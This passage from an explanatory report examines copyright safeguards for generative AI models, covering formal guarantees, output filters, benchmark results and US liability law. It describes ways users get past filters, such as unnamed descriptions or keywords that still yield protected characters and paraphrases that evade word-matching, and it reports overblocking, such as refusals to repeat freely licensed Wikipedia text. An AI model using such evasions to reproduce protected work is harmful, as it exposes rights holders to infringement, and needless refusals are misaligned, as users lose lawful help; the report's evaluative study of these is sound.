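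Lowering *k* only slows this down, because NAF limits what each answer reveals but not what a user can learn from all of them together. If *k* is 0.1, the model can still output the correct bit about 54 percent of the time. A user who asked for the same bit about 1,000 times and took the more common answer would be right 99 percent of the time.

No sensible developer would build either of these models, and Cohen accepts that NAF may still be useful in practice. But the results show that satisfying the definition does not prove that a model will not copy. Experiments also provide some evidence of this weakness. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked a version of the method that rejects any output much more likely under the real model than under a safe one. They tested an image model with prompts only a few words long. When they used a picture's original caption, the model produced an infringing picture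 in 0.4 percent of single attempts. When they made many attempts and kept the closest match, the rate rose to about 14 percent. Prompts written by an algorithm designed for the attack raised it to 77 percent.

Cohen points out that the attackers already knew which picture they wanted and that their version of the method differed from the original. Even so, Cohen considers the results strong evidence against the method.

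### Protecting users who would not copy anyway

Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if one fixed procedure can extract works from any dataset the method might use, given only the works' ideas. Nobody following such a procedure could know the contents of every possible dataset in advance, so the copying must be attributable to the model. A useful definition of copyright protection must exclude tainted methods, and NAF does not.

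Cohen's alternative is based on the clean room, a procedure companies use to make a compatible product without copying the original. One team describes what the product does, and a second team that has never seen the product builds a new version from the description. Altai rewrote its scheduling software in a similar way.

For each protected work, Cohen imagines the same user working in a "clean room", with a model trained on data from which the developer has removed that work and everything derived from it. A user is blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work in its clean room is at most a small number, β. The same must be true of protected works that were never in the data, directly or through derivatives. A training method gives clean-room protection if every blameless user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model is at most another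 small number, κ.

Suppose Ana asks for a story about a late brother and a station clock. The definition protects her if she would almost never have ended up with anything like the story about Marta had the model not seen it. Ben pastes in the story about Marta and asks for light edits. He is not protected, because he would have copied it in the clean room too.

The definition addresses both earlier failures because it covers everything a user does with the model, including long series of prompts and prompts based on a work's ideas. Cohen proves that, under mild assumptions, it excludes tainted methods. The definition also allows for users who know protected works from elsewhere. Someone who owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham* can still be blameless when writing a children's book.

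### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is one way to provide this protection. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one item from the data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance called δ. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5. Developers usually do this by adding random noise during training, which makes the model less accurate.

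Researchers had often suggested that differential privacy would prevent copying if the data contained no duplicates. Cohen proves this for what he calls golden datasets, in which at most one item derives from any protected work. A golden dataset may contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright.

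The proof is short. In a golden dataset, removing a protected work and its derivatives removes at most one item. Differential privacy therefore limits the user's chance of copying that work to e^ε times the chance in the clean room, plus δ. Because the limit applies to the trained model, it also covers whatever the user does with the model afterward. Adding up the limits for all *N* protected works that the dataset draws on, and allowing for works outside it, gives:

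chance of copying ≤ (e^ε*N* + 1)β + *N*δ

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could keep β between one in a million and one in a billion. The table shows what the formula then guarantees if δ is small enough to ignore.

| Protected works | ε | β | Limit on the chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | One in a billion | 1 in 18,000 |
| 20,000 | 5 | One in a billion | 1 in 340 |
| 200,000 | 5 | One in a billion | 1 in 34 |
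| 200,000 | 5 | One in a million | None, because the result is above 1 |

Cohen illustrates the formula with 200,000 works and an ε of 5. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one in ten chance of copying, and a bestselling novelist only one in a billion. The formula then gives a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the toast and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the novel. Cohen gives much easier targets, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, apparently because the calculation leaves out the factor of 148. On the corrected figures, even the person writing the toast would have to be very careful. The novelist would do better to write without the model, as Cohen also suggests.

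The formula probably overstates the risk, because it adds up risks that are often close to zero. Someone who asks for a realistic picture of a bird is very unlikely to get Dr. Seuss's Cat in the Hat. Counting only the works that express similar ideas would give a better limit, but would require knowing which works those are.

Golden data is the greater practical obstacle. Cohen thinks that a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless". Licensing alone would not solve the problem, because a licensed parody can contain expression from an unlicensed work. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) reports that fully private training also remains costly or impractical for large diffusion models, which many image generators use. It proposes instead estimating privacy when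 a model produces samples, but warns that such estimates could give "a false sense of security".

Cohen sees more promise in fine-tuning an existing model on a small golden dataset. The theorem would then protect users from copying the works in that dataset, but not works the original model had memorized. If the original model recited a novel to a user who had done nothing to prompt it, that user would be blameworthy under the definition, because the model would also have recited the novel in the clean room. To avoid this, the developer would have to apply the conditions to the original training data as well.

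### What the proof leaves to others

The theorem uses two functions that Cohen takes as given. One, called SubSim, takes a work and returns everything substantially similar to it. The other, called ideas, returns the work's ideas. "We never actually compute SubSim nor ideas," Cohen writes. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which outputs are too similar to a work, or which parts of the work are ideas.

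Cohen regards this as an advantage, because the proof holds whether the first function represents the opinion of a jury, a judge or anyone else. It holds even if a work is similar only to itself, so that only an exact copy can infringe. But the proof would be equally valid if Judge Hand had drawn the line in *Nichols* somewhere else, so it cannot help anyone decide where ideas end and expression begins.

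The developer does have to answer one legal question, whether each item in the data derives from a protected work. This can be as hard as judging an output. If the data contained both *Top Gun: Maverick* and the magazine article about the flying school, for instance, the developer would have to decide whether the film derived from the article in the relevant sense. Paramount and the heirs of the article's writer disputed a very similar question for years.

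Caution is easier with training data than with outputs, though. A developer who isn't sure about the film can leave it out and lose only one item of data. When a filter's result for an output is uncertain, the system has to refuse the user or risk infringement, and the same choice arises with every uncertain output.

Users can't check the other main condition, because nobody can observe what they would have done in the clean room. Cohen believes people can use a model creatively without copying the works they know, but concedes "I don't have a good answer" as to why.

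### The objection that copyright is not privacy

Elkin-Koren and colleagues object to the whole approach. NAF and differential privacy both limit how much one item of data can affect the result, which makes sense for privacy. If a model reveals someone's medical diagnosis, the harm is the same however the model words it. But copyright protects only expression, such as wording, and encourages later authors to use everything else.

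These methods are therefore too strict in some cases. In *Nash v. CBS*, a court allowed the broadcaster to use a writer's theory about the capture of the gangster John Dillinger, along with the writer's evidence, such as planted fingerprints. If the theory had appeared in only one book, a model trained without that book would be unlikely to mention it, and a near access-free model with a low *k* would rarely mention it either. The methods can also be too strict about parody. The rap group 2 Live Crew had a fair use defense for their parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", but a model that behaves as though it had not been trained on the song is unlikely to write such a parody.

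NAF lets the developer choose the safe models, but choosing a suitable one for Orbison's song is not enough to allow a lawful parody of it. That model could be trained on the song and learn to use only what the law permits, but the final model also has to stay close to the safe model for every other work. Suppose that the safe model for Orbison's song gives a lawful parody a probability of 0.01, and that the safe model for some other song, which was not trained on Orbison's, gives it 10⁻¹². If *k* is 10, the final model can give the parody a probability of only about 10⁻⁹. To allow the parody, every safe model would have to be trained on Orbison's song, and someone would still have to teach them which uses of it are lawful.

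The methods can also be too lenient, as the example of Warhol's portraits shows, because protected expression may reach a model through other works.

Cohen replies that this objection is a "straw man" because nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a privacy formula. On this view, a developer who wants to prevent infringement needs a sufficient condition, which can be improved if it is too strict but fails if it is too lenient. The golden data requirement is meant to fix the leniency by counting derivatives as well as originals.

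That is a fair answer for a developer who mainly wants to avoid lawsuits. It is less satisfactory for one who wants a system to respect the idea–expression distinction, because it allows the system to withhold ideas, facts and lawful parodies. Differential privacy in particular treats a rare fact and a rare sentence the same way. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, written later with Adi Haviv, the four critics are less hostile to the comparison with a model that was never trained on the work. They include it among their four questions about an output, but only alongside questions about protected expression.

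Another objection is to the legal argument behind NAF. As Cohen reports, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a defendant who copied from the plaintiff cannot escape liability by showing that the same material was available elsewhere. Cohen agrees. A developer whose model learned from the novel cannot claim independent creation just because a hypothetical model might have produced the same passage. NAF can reduce legal risk only by making similar outputs rarer. Vyas and colleagues leave open whether courts would accept their approach.

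NAF also does not address the dispute over whether a model that has memorized works is itself an unlawful copy. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could store all its training data and still satisfy the definition, as long as it never produced anything too close to a protected work. If courts treat such a model as a copy, they may order remedies beyond damages. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that plaintiffs in numerous cases have asked courts to order the destruction of models, and that removing individual works from a trained model is not simple.

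## Steering and blocking outputs, and how well it works

Developers cannot easily give a large general-purpose model the guarantees that Cohen and others have proved, so they also use simpler methods that change the prompt, steer the sampling or block the finished output. Each method looks for something a program can check, such as a name or a run of matching words, rather than applying a legal test. It therefore works only as well as that feature indicates protected expression.

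| Method | What triggers it | Protected material it can miss | Free material it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | A listed name in the prompt | A character the user describes without naming | News, criticism and parody about the character |
| Prompt rewriting | A name or description in the prompt | Distinctive features that survive the rewriting | Artists' styles |
| Negative prompt | A list of unwanted features | Characters that nobody listed | A red hat on an unrelated character |
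| Word-matching filter | A run of words from a listed text | Paraphrases and copied plots | Quotations and stock phrases |
| Combining two models | Text that only one model finds likely | Works that both models have seen | Facts that only one model has seen |
| Genericization | An output unlike the model's other outputs | Characters that the model draws by default | New or unusual ideas |
| Output classifier | A character it recognizes | Less famous characters | Public-domain versions and parodies |

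### Stopping copied text

The easiest safeguard to add for text is a standing instruction telling the model not to reproduce copyrighted material. He et al., who developed anchored decoding, tried this on the 16 novels in their study and found that it barely reduced copying. One model, Qwen 2.5 72B, copied slightly more with the instruction. But these were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the same instruction may work better in a finished chatbot.

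A word-matching filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The best-known version, MemFree, lists every run of, say, ten words in a set of protected texts. Whenever the model's next word would complete a listed run, the filter discards that word and the model uses its next choice. ChatGPT's filter, which OpenAI described in the authors' lawsuit, uses a similar list.

Suppose the list includes the story about Marta, which begins "Every night Marta wound the station clock back four minutes". MemFree lets the model write the first nine words but blocks "minutes". If the model writes "hours" instead, it can copy the next nine words of the story before MemFree blocks another. It could therefore reproduce the whole story with only one word in ten changed. *SCOPE* (2025), which proposes a different safeguard, notes that paraphrases and minor edits can get past MemFree.

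CP-Fuse works without a list of protected texts. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, start from the two-model method for near access-freeness, which keeps each protected work out of one half of the training data. They combine the models one token at a time:

log *p* = α log *p*₁ + β log *p*₂ + a constant

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models give a possible next token, and *p* is its probability in the combined model. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. CP-Fuse recalculates the weights α and β for every token, based on the probability each model gives the text so far. If Model 1 gives that text a much higher probability than Model 2 does, Model 1 may be reproducing memorized text, so CP-Fuse gives Model 2 more influence over the next token.

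To test this, the researchers made models memorize their training data. They split collections of stories, mathematics abstracts and Python programs into two sets of 3,000 items each, and trained a model on each set for 50 passes. They then gave the models the beginnings of these items and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced. The table shows the average length, in characters, of exact matches in the worst 5 percent of outputs for the first half of the data. The last two columns show a code plagiarism detector's score, where 1 means complete copying, and the share of programming problems solved in a separate test.

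| Method | Stories | Abstracts | Code | Code plagiarism | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,316 | 1,398 | 1,470 | 1.00 | 43% |
| Instruction not to copy | 1,118 | 1,023 | 1,361 | 1.00 | 41% |
| MemFree | 64 | 111 | 165 | 0.99 | 32% |
| Two models, equal weights | 37 | 342 | 273 | 1.00 | 45% |
| CP-Fuse | 28 | 56 | 70 | 0.03 | 47% |

MemFree cut exact matches in code by almost 90 percent, yet the plagiarism detector still gave its programs nearly the maximum score. Abad and colleagues found that MemFree often avoided an exact match by adding a space or misspelling a word. In code, it sometimes renamed a variable partway through, which broke the program. CP-Fuse avoids these errors because it chooses tokens that are plausible under at least one of the models.

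CP-Fuse's results are strong, but the researchers split the data so that each item appeared in only one half, which would be hard to do with a widely quoted novel. They leave tests on larger models and real books or songs to future work.

Filters that look for matching text therefore suit thinly protected works, such as news reports, much better than novels.

### Characters without their names

The simplest safeguard for image generators is to refuse any prompt that names a listed character. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* that this achieves little by itself. They tested 50 well-known characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, mainly with Playground v2.5, an open image model. The model drew about 30 of the 50 when the prompt was just the character's name, and about 24 when it was a 60-word description of the character's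 appearance without the name.

Much shorter prompts also worked. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario, and five well-chosen keywords did almost as well as the long descriptions. The most effective keywords were those that often appear alongside a character's name in LAION, a large public collection of captioned images. This fits Sag's explanation of the Snoopy problem. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked requests that used the names of protected characters, but some of the long descriptions still produced them.

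A name blocklist can also refuse lawful requests, because copyright does not protect names.

Developers use prompt rewriting to address both problems. Before a prompt reaches the image model, a language model replaces it with a longer one that is supposed to describe a different character. The researchers imitated the system in DALL·E by giving GPT-4 DALL·E's own instructions. When the prompt was "Mario", GPT-4's version described a character from "the world of classic video games" with a bushy mustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. It omitted the name but listed the combination of features that copyright protects. Rewriting more than halved the number of characters that Playground drew, from about 30 to 14. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the LAION keywords on average than those that didn't.

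A negative prompt tells the image model what to leave out. At each sampling step, the model makes one prediction for the user's prompt and another for the negative prompt, then exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = negative + *s* × (wanted − negative)

The researchers set *s*, the strength of the effect, to 3. If the negative prompt is "red hat", each step moves the picture away from what the model would draw for a red hat. The next table shows how many of the 50 characters appeared, averaged over three runs.

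| Negative prompt | Prompt is the character's name | Prompt is rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Using "copyrighted character" as a negative prompt did not help, presumably because copyright is a legal status with no particular appearance. Naming the character did help, and combining prompt rewriting with the longest negative prompt reduced the number of characters generated to about four. With the same combination, the other open image models still generated between two and five characters, and a video model generated 11.

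A system can use a negative prompt like this only after the character to avoid has been identified. The researchers assume that it has been, and show that a language model can often identify the character from the user's prompt. That should be easiest for characters as famous as the 50 in the test. The researchers' automatic detector disagreed with the majority of human judges on 17.5 percent of 200 sampled pictures, so small differences between the totals mean little.

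### Releasing the most generic picture

In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) try to keep protected characters out of generated images without having to recognize them. Their method relies on the principle that more original works get broader protection. If a system generates several pictures and releases the least original one, that picture should be less likely to contain someone else's distinctive expression.

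They define a picture's originality as its average distance from the pictures people would ordinarily make on the same subject. Nobody has a complete collection of those, so they use a model's outputs as a substitute. To estimate the originality of a picture *c* for a given prompt, they generate *n* pictures *y*₁ to *y*ₙ from that prompt and calculate:

originality of *c* = (*d*(*c*, *y*₁) + … + *d*(*c*, *y*ₙ)) / *n*

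The distance *d* is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two pictures' embeddings, so it is close to zero when the pictures look alike. The result depends on the prompt. Mickey Mouse is highly original compared with pictures of "a mouse", but would be much less original compared with pictures generated from a detailed description of him.

Genericization applies the formula to the generated pictures themselves. It calculates each picture's average distance from the other *n* − 1 and releases the picture with the lowest average. Suppose a request for a character with a mustache produces three ordinary men, A, B and C, and a fourth picture, M, that looks like Mario. The distances in this example are invented.

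| | A | B | C | M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 | – | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| M | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | – | 0.60 |

The system releases B. It doesn't need to know who Mario is, only that M is the odd one out.

The method fails when the protected character is what the model usually draws. If three of the four pictures looked like Mario and the fourth showed an ordinary man, with distances of 0.1 between the Marios and 0.6 from each Mario to the man, each Mario would average about 0.27 and the man 0.6, so the system would release a Mario. Chiba-Okabe and Su found the underlying problem in practice with the prompt "an Italian plumber". The image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) associated the phrase so strongly with Mario that a picture of him scored as less original than the model's typical output.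 This is the Spider-Man problem again, in which a frequency score wrongly rates a famous character as generic.

The method worked as intended when prompts described Mario or Winnie the Pooh in more neutral terms. For each character, the researchers generated 10,000 pictures in groups of 40 and kept the most generic picture from each group. The 250 pictures they kept included far fewer close matches to the character and none of the five closest.

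PREGen, a system designed for practical use, combines genericization with prompt rewriting and negative prompts. A language model first rewrites the user's prompt to remove references to protected characters, then writes 20 variations of the rewritten prompt. The image model generates one image from each variation, using a negative prompt, and PREGen releases the most generic of the 20. Varying the wording makes it less likely that one phrase, such as "Italian plumber", will dominate the set.

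The researchers tested PREGen on the same 50 characters. The table gives the average number that appeared in three runs.

| Prompt | Method | Playground v2.5 | PixArt-α | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | None | 39.3 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| | Rewriting and negative prompt | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| | PREGen | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 50-word description | None | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| | Rewriting and negative prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
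| | PREGen | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

PREGen did at least as well as the older combination in every column, and at least halved the number of characters when the prompt was a name. However, rewriting and negative prompts already accounted for most of the reduction, and PREGen never removed more than about three further characters out of 50.

It is also unclear how much of that improvement comes from genericization. PREGen adds another round of rewriting and also chooses the most generic picture, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Using 20 pictures instead of five made the results fit the request better but had no obvious effect on how many protected characters appeared. If the choice of picture accounted for most of the improvement, a larger set would probably have reduced that number more.

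Generating 20 pictures to release one takes a lot of computation, although generating ten gave results about as good as the older combination or better. The researchers also warn that the most typical picture may reinforce stereotypes. If a model usually draws doctors as men, its most typical picture of a doctor will probably show a man.

Like other frequency scores, genericization can remove unusual ideas as well as protected expression. If a user asks for a plumber who repairs pipes inside a whale, and only one of the 20 pictures includes the whale, the method will tend to discard that picture, even though the whale may be why the user made the request.

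### Commercial image generators in March 2026

In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues at Sony AI tested how commercial systems handled such requests. They sent 14 image models, 11 of them proprietary, 1,809 prompts about 201 subjects (characters, celebrities and company logos). A third of the prompts named the subject, and the rest described it in sentences or keywords without naming it. An automatic detector checked the pictures for recognizable material.

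| Model | Prompts refused | Recognizable material produced |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Three proprietary Stability AI models | about 1% | 38–42% |
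| Three open models | 0% | 34–44% |

Most of the models produced recognizable material for 30 to 45 percent of the prompts. The three that refused most often were well below that range, but so was DALL·E 3, which refused only 11 percent. Prompt rewriting might explain DALL·E 3's low rate, because a rewritten request can produce a harmless picture where a blocklist would produce a refusal. According to the Sony researchers, prompt rewriting is the only safeguard that OpenAI's published description of DALL·E 3 specifically links to intellectual property. But DALL·E 3 is also an older model and may simply have drawn fewer recognizable subjects.

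The Amazon and Runway models refused about 80 percent of the prompts that named their subject. Most of the prompts they did not refuse were about logos, so they refused named characters and celebrities almost every time. Removing the name made refusal much less likely. On average, the 14 models refused only 7 to 8 percent of prompts without a name. They produced recognizable material for 27 to 28 percent of those prompts, compared with about 50 percent of prompts with a name.

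These averages do not measure copyright risk, because 765 of the 1,809 prompts concerned celebrities or logos, which mostly fall under other laws. Based on the published breakdown, the 60-word descriptions and keyword lists for fictional characters led to a refusal about 10 percent of the time and to recognizable material about 34 percent of the time. The overall rate of recognizable material is lower largely because the models rarely produced a recognizable celebrity from a description. Superheroes were the worst group, at 47 to 48 percent.

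A blocklist of famous names should protect famous characters more than obscure ones. The models refused prompts about better-known subjects 1.2 times as often as prompts about "less mainstream" ones, but they also produced the better-known subjects 1.7 times as often. Even the "less mainstream" subjects were familiar enough for a small language model to list them, so the test provides little evidence about characters from small publishers.

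Several features of the test make the exact percentages uncertain. A language model wrote most of the prompts, and those that named a subject also gave its category and origin, such as DC Comics, which may have triggered more refusals than ordinary requests would. The researchers could see that a request had been filtered but not why, so they could not tell whether a system had blocked the name or the picture. Nobody checked the detector's results on these pictures by hand. It flagged only about 30 percent of all the pictures from prompts without names, so it must have raised fewer false alarms than in its earlier test, but some of those flags were probably still mistakes. Developers may also have changed their safeguards since March.

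### Blocking what people are free to use

Sony AI's test could not measure the opposite error, refusing lawful requests, because every prompt was about a known character, celebrity or logo. If a model refuses to draw a tall, athletic woman with a tiara, a lasso and a suit of armor, nobody can tell whether it would have produced a copy of Wonder Woman or an original warrior. To find out how often a system makes this error, researchers have to send it requests that they know are lawful.

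*SHIELD* (2024) proposes a safeguard for language models and includes tests on books in the public domain. For these books, it reverses the usual scoring, so a longer match with the original counts as a success and a refusal counts as an error. This is a fair test of whether a system correctly identifies books in the public domain, but a model could pass it and still refuse to discuss the ideas in a protected book.

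*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also reports overblocking. OpenAI's GPT models occasionally refused on copyright grounds when asked to repeat passages from Wikipedia. The study calls these refusals "overly cautious", since Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its text if they credit it and keep the same license.

The biographies in the anchored decoding tests give a partial measure of how well each method preserves facts. Among settings that met the same target for reducing copying, He and colleagues found that evidence supported at best 37 percent of the claims with MemFree and 20 percent with CP-Fuse, compared with 53 percent for anchored decoding. The comparison is a little unfair to CP-Fuse, which the researchers ran with one small model and one large one, although it was designed for two equally capable models. The test also counts only errors in what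 a model wrote, not facts it left out.

For pictures, the usual measures don't show whether users got the specific character they wanted. He, Huang and colleagues scored how well each picture matched the user's intent, and the score rose slightly with their best combination of safeguards, from 0.75 to 0.81. But for Mickey Mouse the score only checks for "a cartoon mouse", so someone who wanted the 1928 Mickey and got an unrelated mouse would count as satisfied.

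Chiba-Okabe and Su added a stricter score that compares the picture with the user's whole prompt. For the 50-word descriptions, Playground scored 0.82 with no safeguards, 0.73 with rewriting and a negative prompt, and 0.69 with PREGen. Some of that drop was necessary, because the descriptions were of protected characters. The score does not distinguish details that had to be removed from details anyone may use, such as a police uniform or overalls.

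The count of protected characters has a similar flaw. The 50 characters include Cinderella, Snow White, Peter Pan and Winnie-the-Pooh, who come from older stories that are now free to use in the United States, though Disney's additions may still be protected. A safeguard scores better for removing any recognizable version, so a developer who tuned a system to this benchmark could also block the free versions.

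Instructions for rewriting prompts can also restrict more than copyright law does. The template that Chiba-Okabe and Su adapted from DALL·E forbids pictures in the style of any artist whose latest work is from after 1912, such as Picasso or Frida Kahlo, but allows the styles of Van Gogh and Goya. The language model has to replace a forbidden artist's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. Copyright generally does not cover style, whatever the date. The 1912 cutoff is too cautious even for the works themselves, because by 2026 US copyright had expired on books and pictures published before 1931. The rule therefore does not follow the idea–expression distinction, though a developer may have other reasons for it, such as keeping good relations with artists.

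Parody is probably the hardest case for these methods, since a parody has to remind people of its target. An output classifier that works perfectly will recognize the target and block the parody. Rewriting and genericization remove the features that make the joke work, and the user may not realize the system has changed the request. Counting refusals would miss this kind of overblocking.

Developers also hear much more about infringing outputs that a filter misses than about lawful ones it blocks. A studio can sue over a missed picture, while a user who wanted a lawful parody usually has no claim and may just give up. Unless developers deliberately test for wrongly blocked outputs, they could keep tightening a filter and see only the benefits.

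A better benchmark would use pairs of similar requests that fall on different sides of the line.

| The system should allow | The system should block |
|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse as he appears in *Steamboat Willie* | Mickey in his robe and hat from *Fantasia* |
| A new scene in Frida Kahlo's style | A close copy of one of her protected paintings |
| A plumber in a video game, with a design of his own | The same request, if the output is Mario |
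| The facts in a news article, in new words and a new order | Eight of the article's ten paragraphs |
| The theme of a recent novel in one sentence | A chapter of the novel with every tenth word changed |

Lawyers would have to choose the pairs, and should leave out disputed cases such as detailed plot summaries. Researchers could then report both error rates, since a system that refused everything would make no mistakes in the right-hand column. They would also need to check that each output in the left-hand column contains what the user asked for, because a system could otherwise pass that test by drawing a generic mouse on a boat.

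## What legal weight a filter carries

A filter that did well on such a benchmark would still occasionally release an infringing output, and American copyright law has no general exception for developers who tried hard to prevent infringement. A filter can still help the developer in court, mostly indirectly, though in one lawsuit against Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, a filter also helped the plaintiffs.

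### Good faith and damages

Direct infringement, in which the defendant does the copying itself, requires no proof of intent, as Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) explains. Suppose a chatbot's filter misses a close paraphrase of the story about Marta and a court finds that the developer made an infringing copy. Unless it has a defense such as fair use, the developer is liable even if it used the best filter available and believed the output was original.

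Good faith matters more when the court sets damages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a successful plaintiff can seek statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The minimum falls to $200 for a defendant who had no reason to know it was infringing, but a copyright notice on the plaintiff's published copies usually rules out this reduction.

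These ranges add up when a suit covers many works. Concord, Universal and ABKCO, three groups of music publishers, are suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs. If they won on every song, statutory damages could range from about $374,000 to $75 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that the publishers' second suit covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. That is roughly $150,000 per song. A filter that worked reasonably well would be evidence against willfulness and could greatly reduce the damages a developer owes, even if it did not prevent liability.

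The lack of a filter can count against a developer. In its complaint, Warner says that Midjourney, unlike its competitors, does not exclude protected works from training, reject infringing prompts or screen outputs, according to JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*. Disney and Universal argue that Midjourney infringed willfully because it ignored their letters, as Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* reports. They also want a court to bar Midjourney from offering its image service without copyright protections, Georgetown Law notes. A court could therefore require a developer to add a filter it had chosen not to build.

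Adding a filter later does not remove liability for earlier outputs. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it introduced its filter for copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### Who makes the copy

A defendant is directly liable only for copying it did itself. When a machine makes the copy, courts look for "volitional conduct", which roughly means the human act that caused that particular copy.

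The idea comes from *Netcom* (1995), in which a user posted allegedly infringing material to an online newsgroup and the network's computers copied it automatically. The court did not treat the network operator as the direct infringer. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to a cable company that let subscribers record programs on its servers. It held that the copy was made by the subscriber who pressed "record", not by the company.

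The AI search company Perplexity relies on that decision. In moving to dismiss suits by the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, it argued that any infringing outputs resulted from users' queries, not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026). It had already made this argument against Encyclopaedia Britannica. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* notes that courts had not previously considered it for a generative AI search engine.

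The main precedent on the other side is *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo's equipment sent a television program to a subscriber who selected it, and the Supreme Court held that Aereo itself was performing the program. Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* (2026) reconciles the cases based on how specific the user's objective was, whether the provider built the system to produce the infringing result, and whether that result came from ordinary use. Aereo designed its whole system around retransmitting broadcasts, while Netcom's copies were a side effect of running a newsgroup server.

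On this reasoning, the answer for a generative model could depend on the prompt. A cable subscriber who presses "record" has chosen a particular program. Someone who types "videogame, plumber" has not chosen Mario, and the model supplies nearly all the expression in the picture. Someone who asks for the full lyrics of a named song is much closer to the subscriber. Haviv and colleagues also emphasize the user's role, but mainly to argue that the model itself is not a copy.

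It is unclear whether a filter would count for or against the developer. A service that inspects every output before releasing it seems more involved than a machine that records whatever the user selects. But the filter is evidence that the developer did not build the system to infringe.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the studios argue that Midjourney makes the infringing pictures itself or, failing that, that it is responsible for its subscribers' copying. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for outputs containing song lyrics, because simple prompts had been enough to produce them.

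### Responsibility for users after *Cox*

If the user makes the copy, the developer can be liable only for the user's infringement. This is secondary liability, which the Supreme Court narrowed in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on March 25, 2026.

Cox, an internet provider, received more than 163,000 infringement notices about its subscribers but disconnected only a handful of customers. Music companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that contributory infringement, one form of secondary liability, requires intent, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough to prove it. A plaintiff must show either that the provider induced the infringement or that its service is "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it has no substantial lawful use.

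Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected to limiting secondary liability to these two theories. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement.

Plaintiffs soon began to drop such claims. The music publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims in the first Anthropic case in April, in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspaper dropped its contributory claim in June. The direct claims in both cases continued, so the dispute over who makes the copy now matters much more.

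Midjourney's July motion against the studios' contributory claim relies on *Cox*. Midjourney says there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). In its reply brief, it argued that the studios needed to show "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement but had mostly offered inferences and the conduct of third parties (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

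The studios say their complaints are "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent to facilitate infringement. They also argue that Midjourney's motion ignores vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Vicarious liability, the other form of secondary liability, applies when a defendant profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It does not require knowledge or intent, and the Supreme Court did not consider it in *Cox*.

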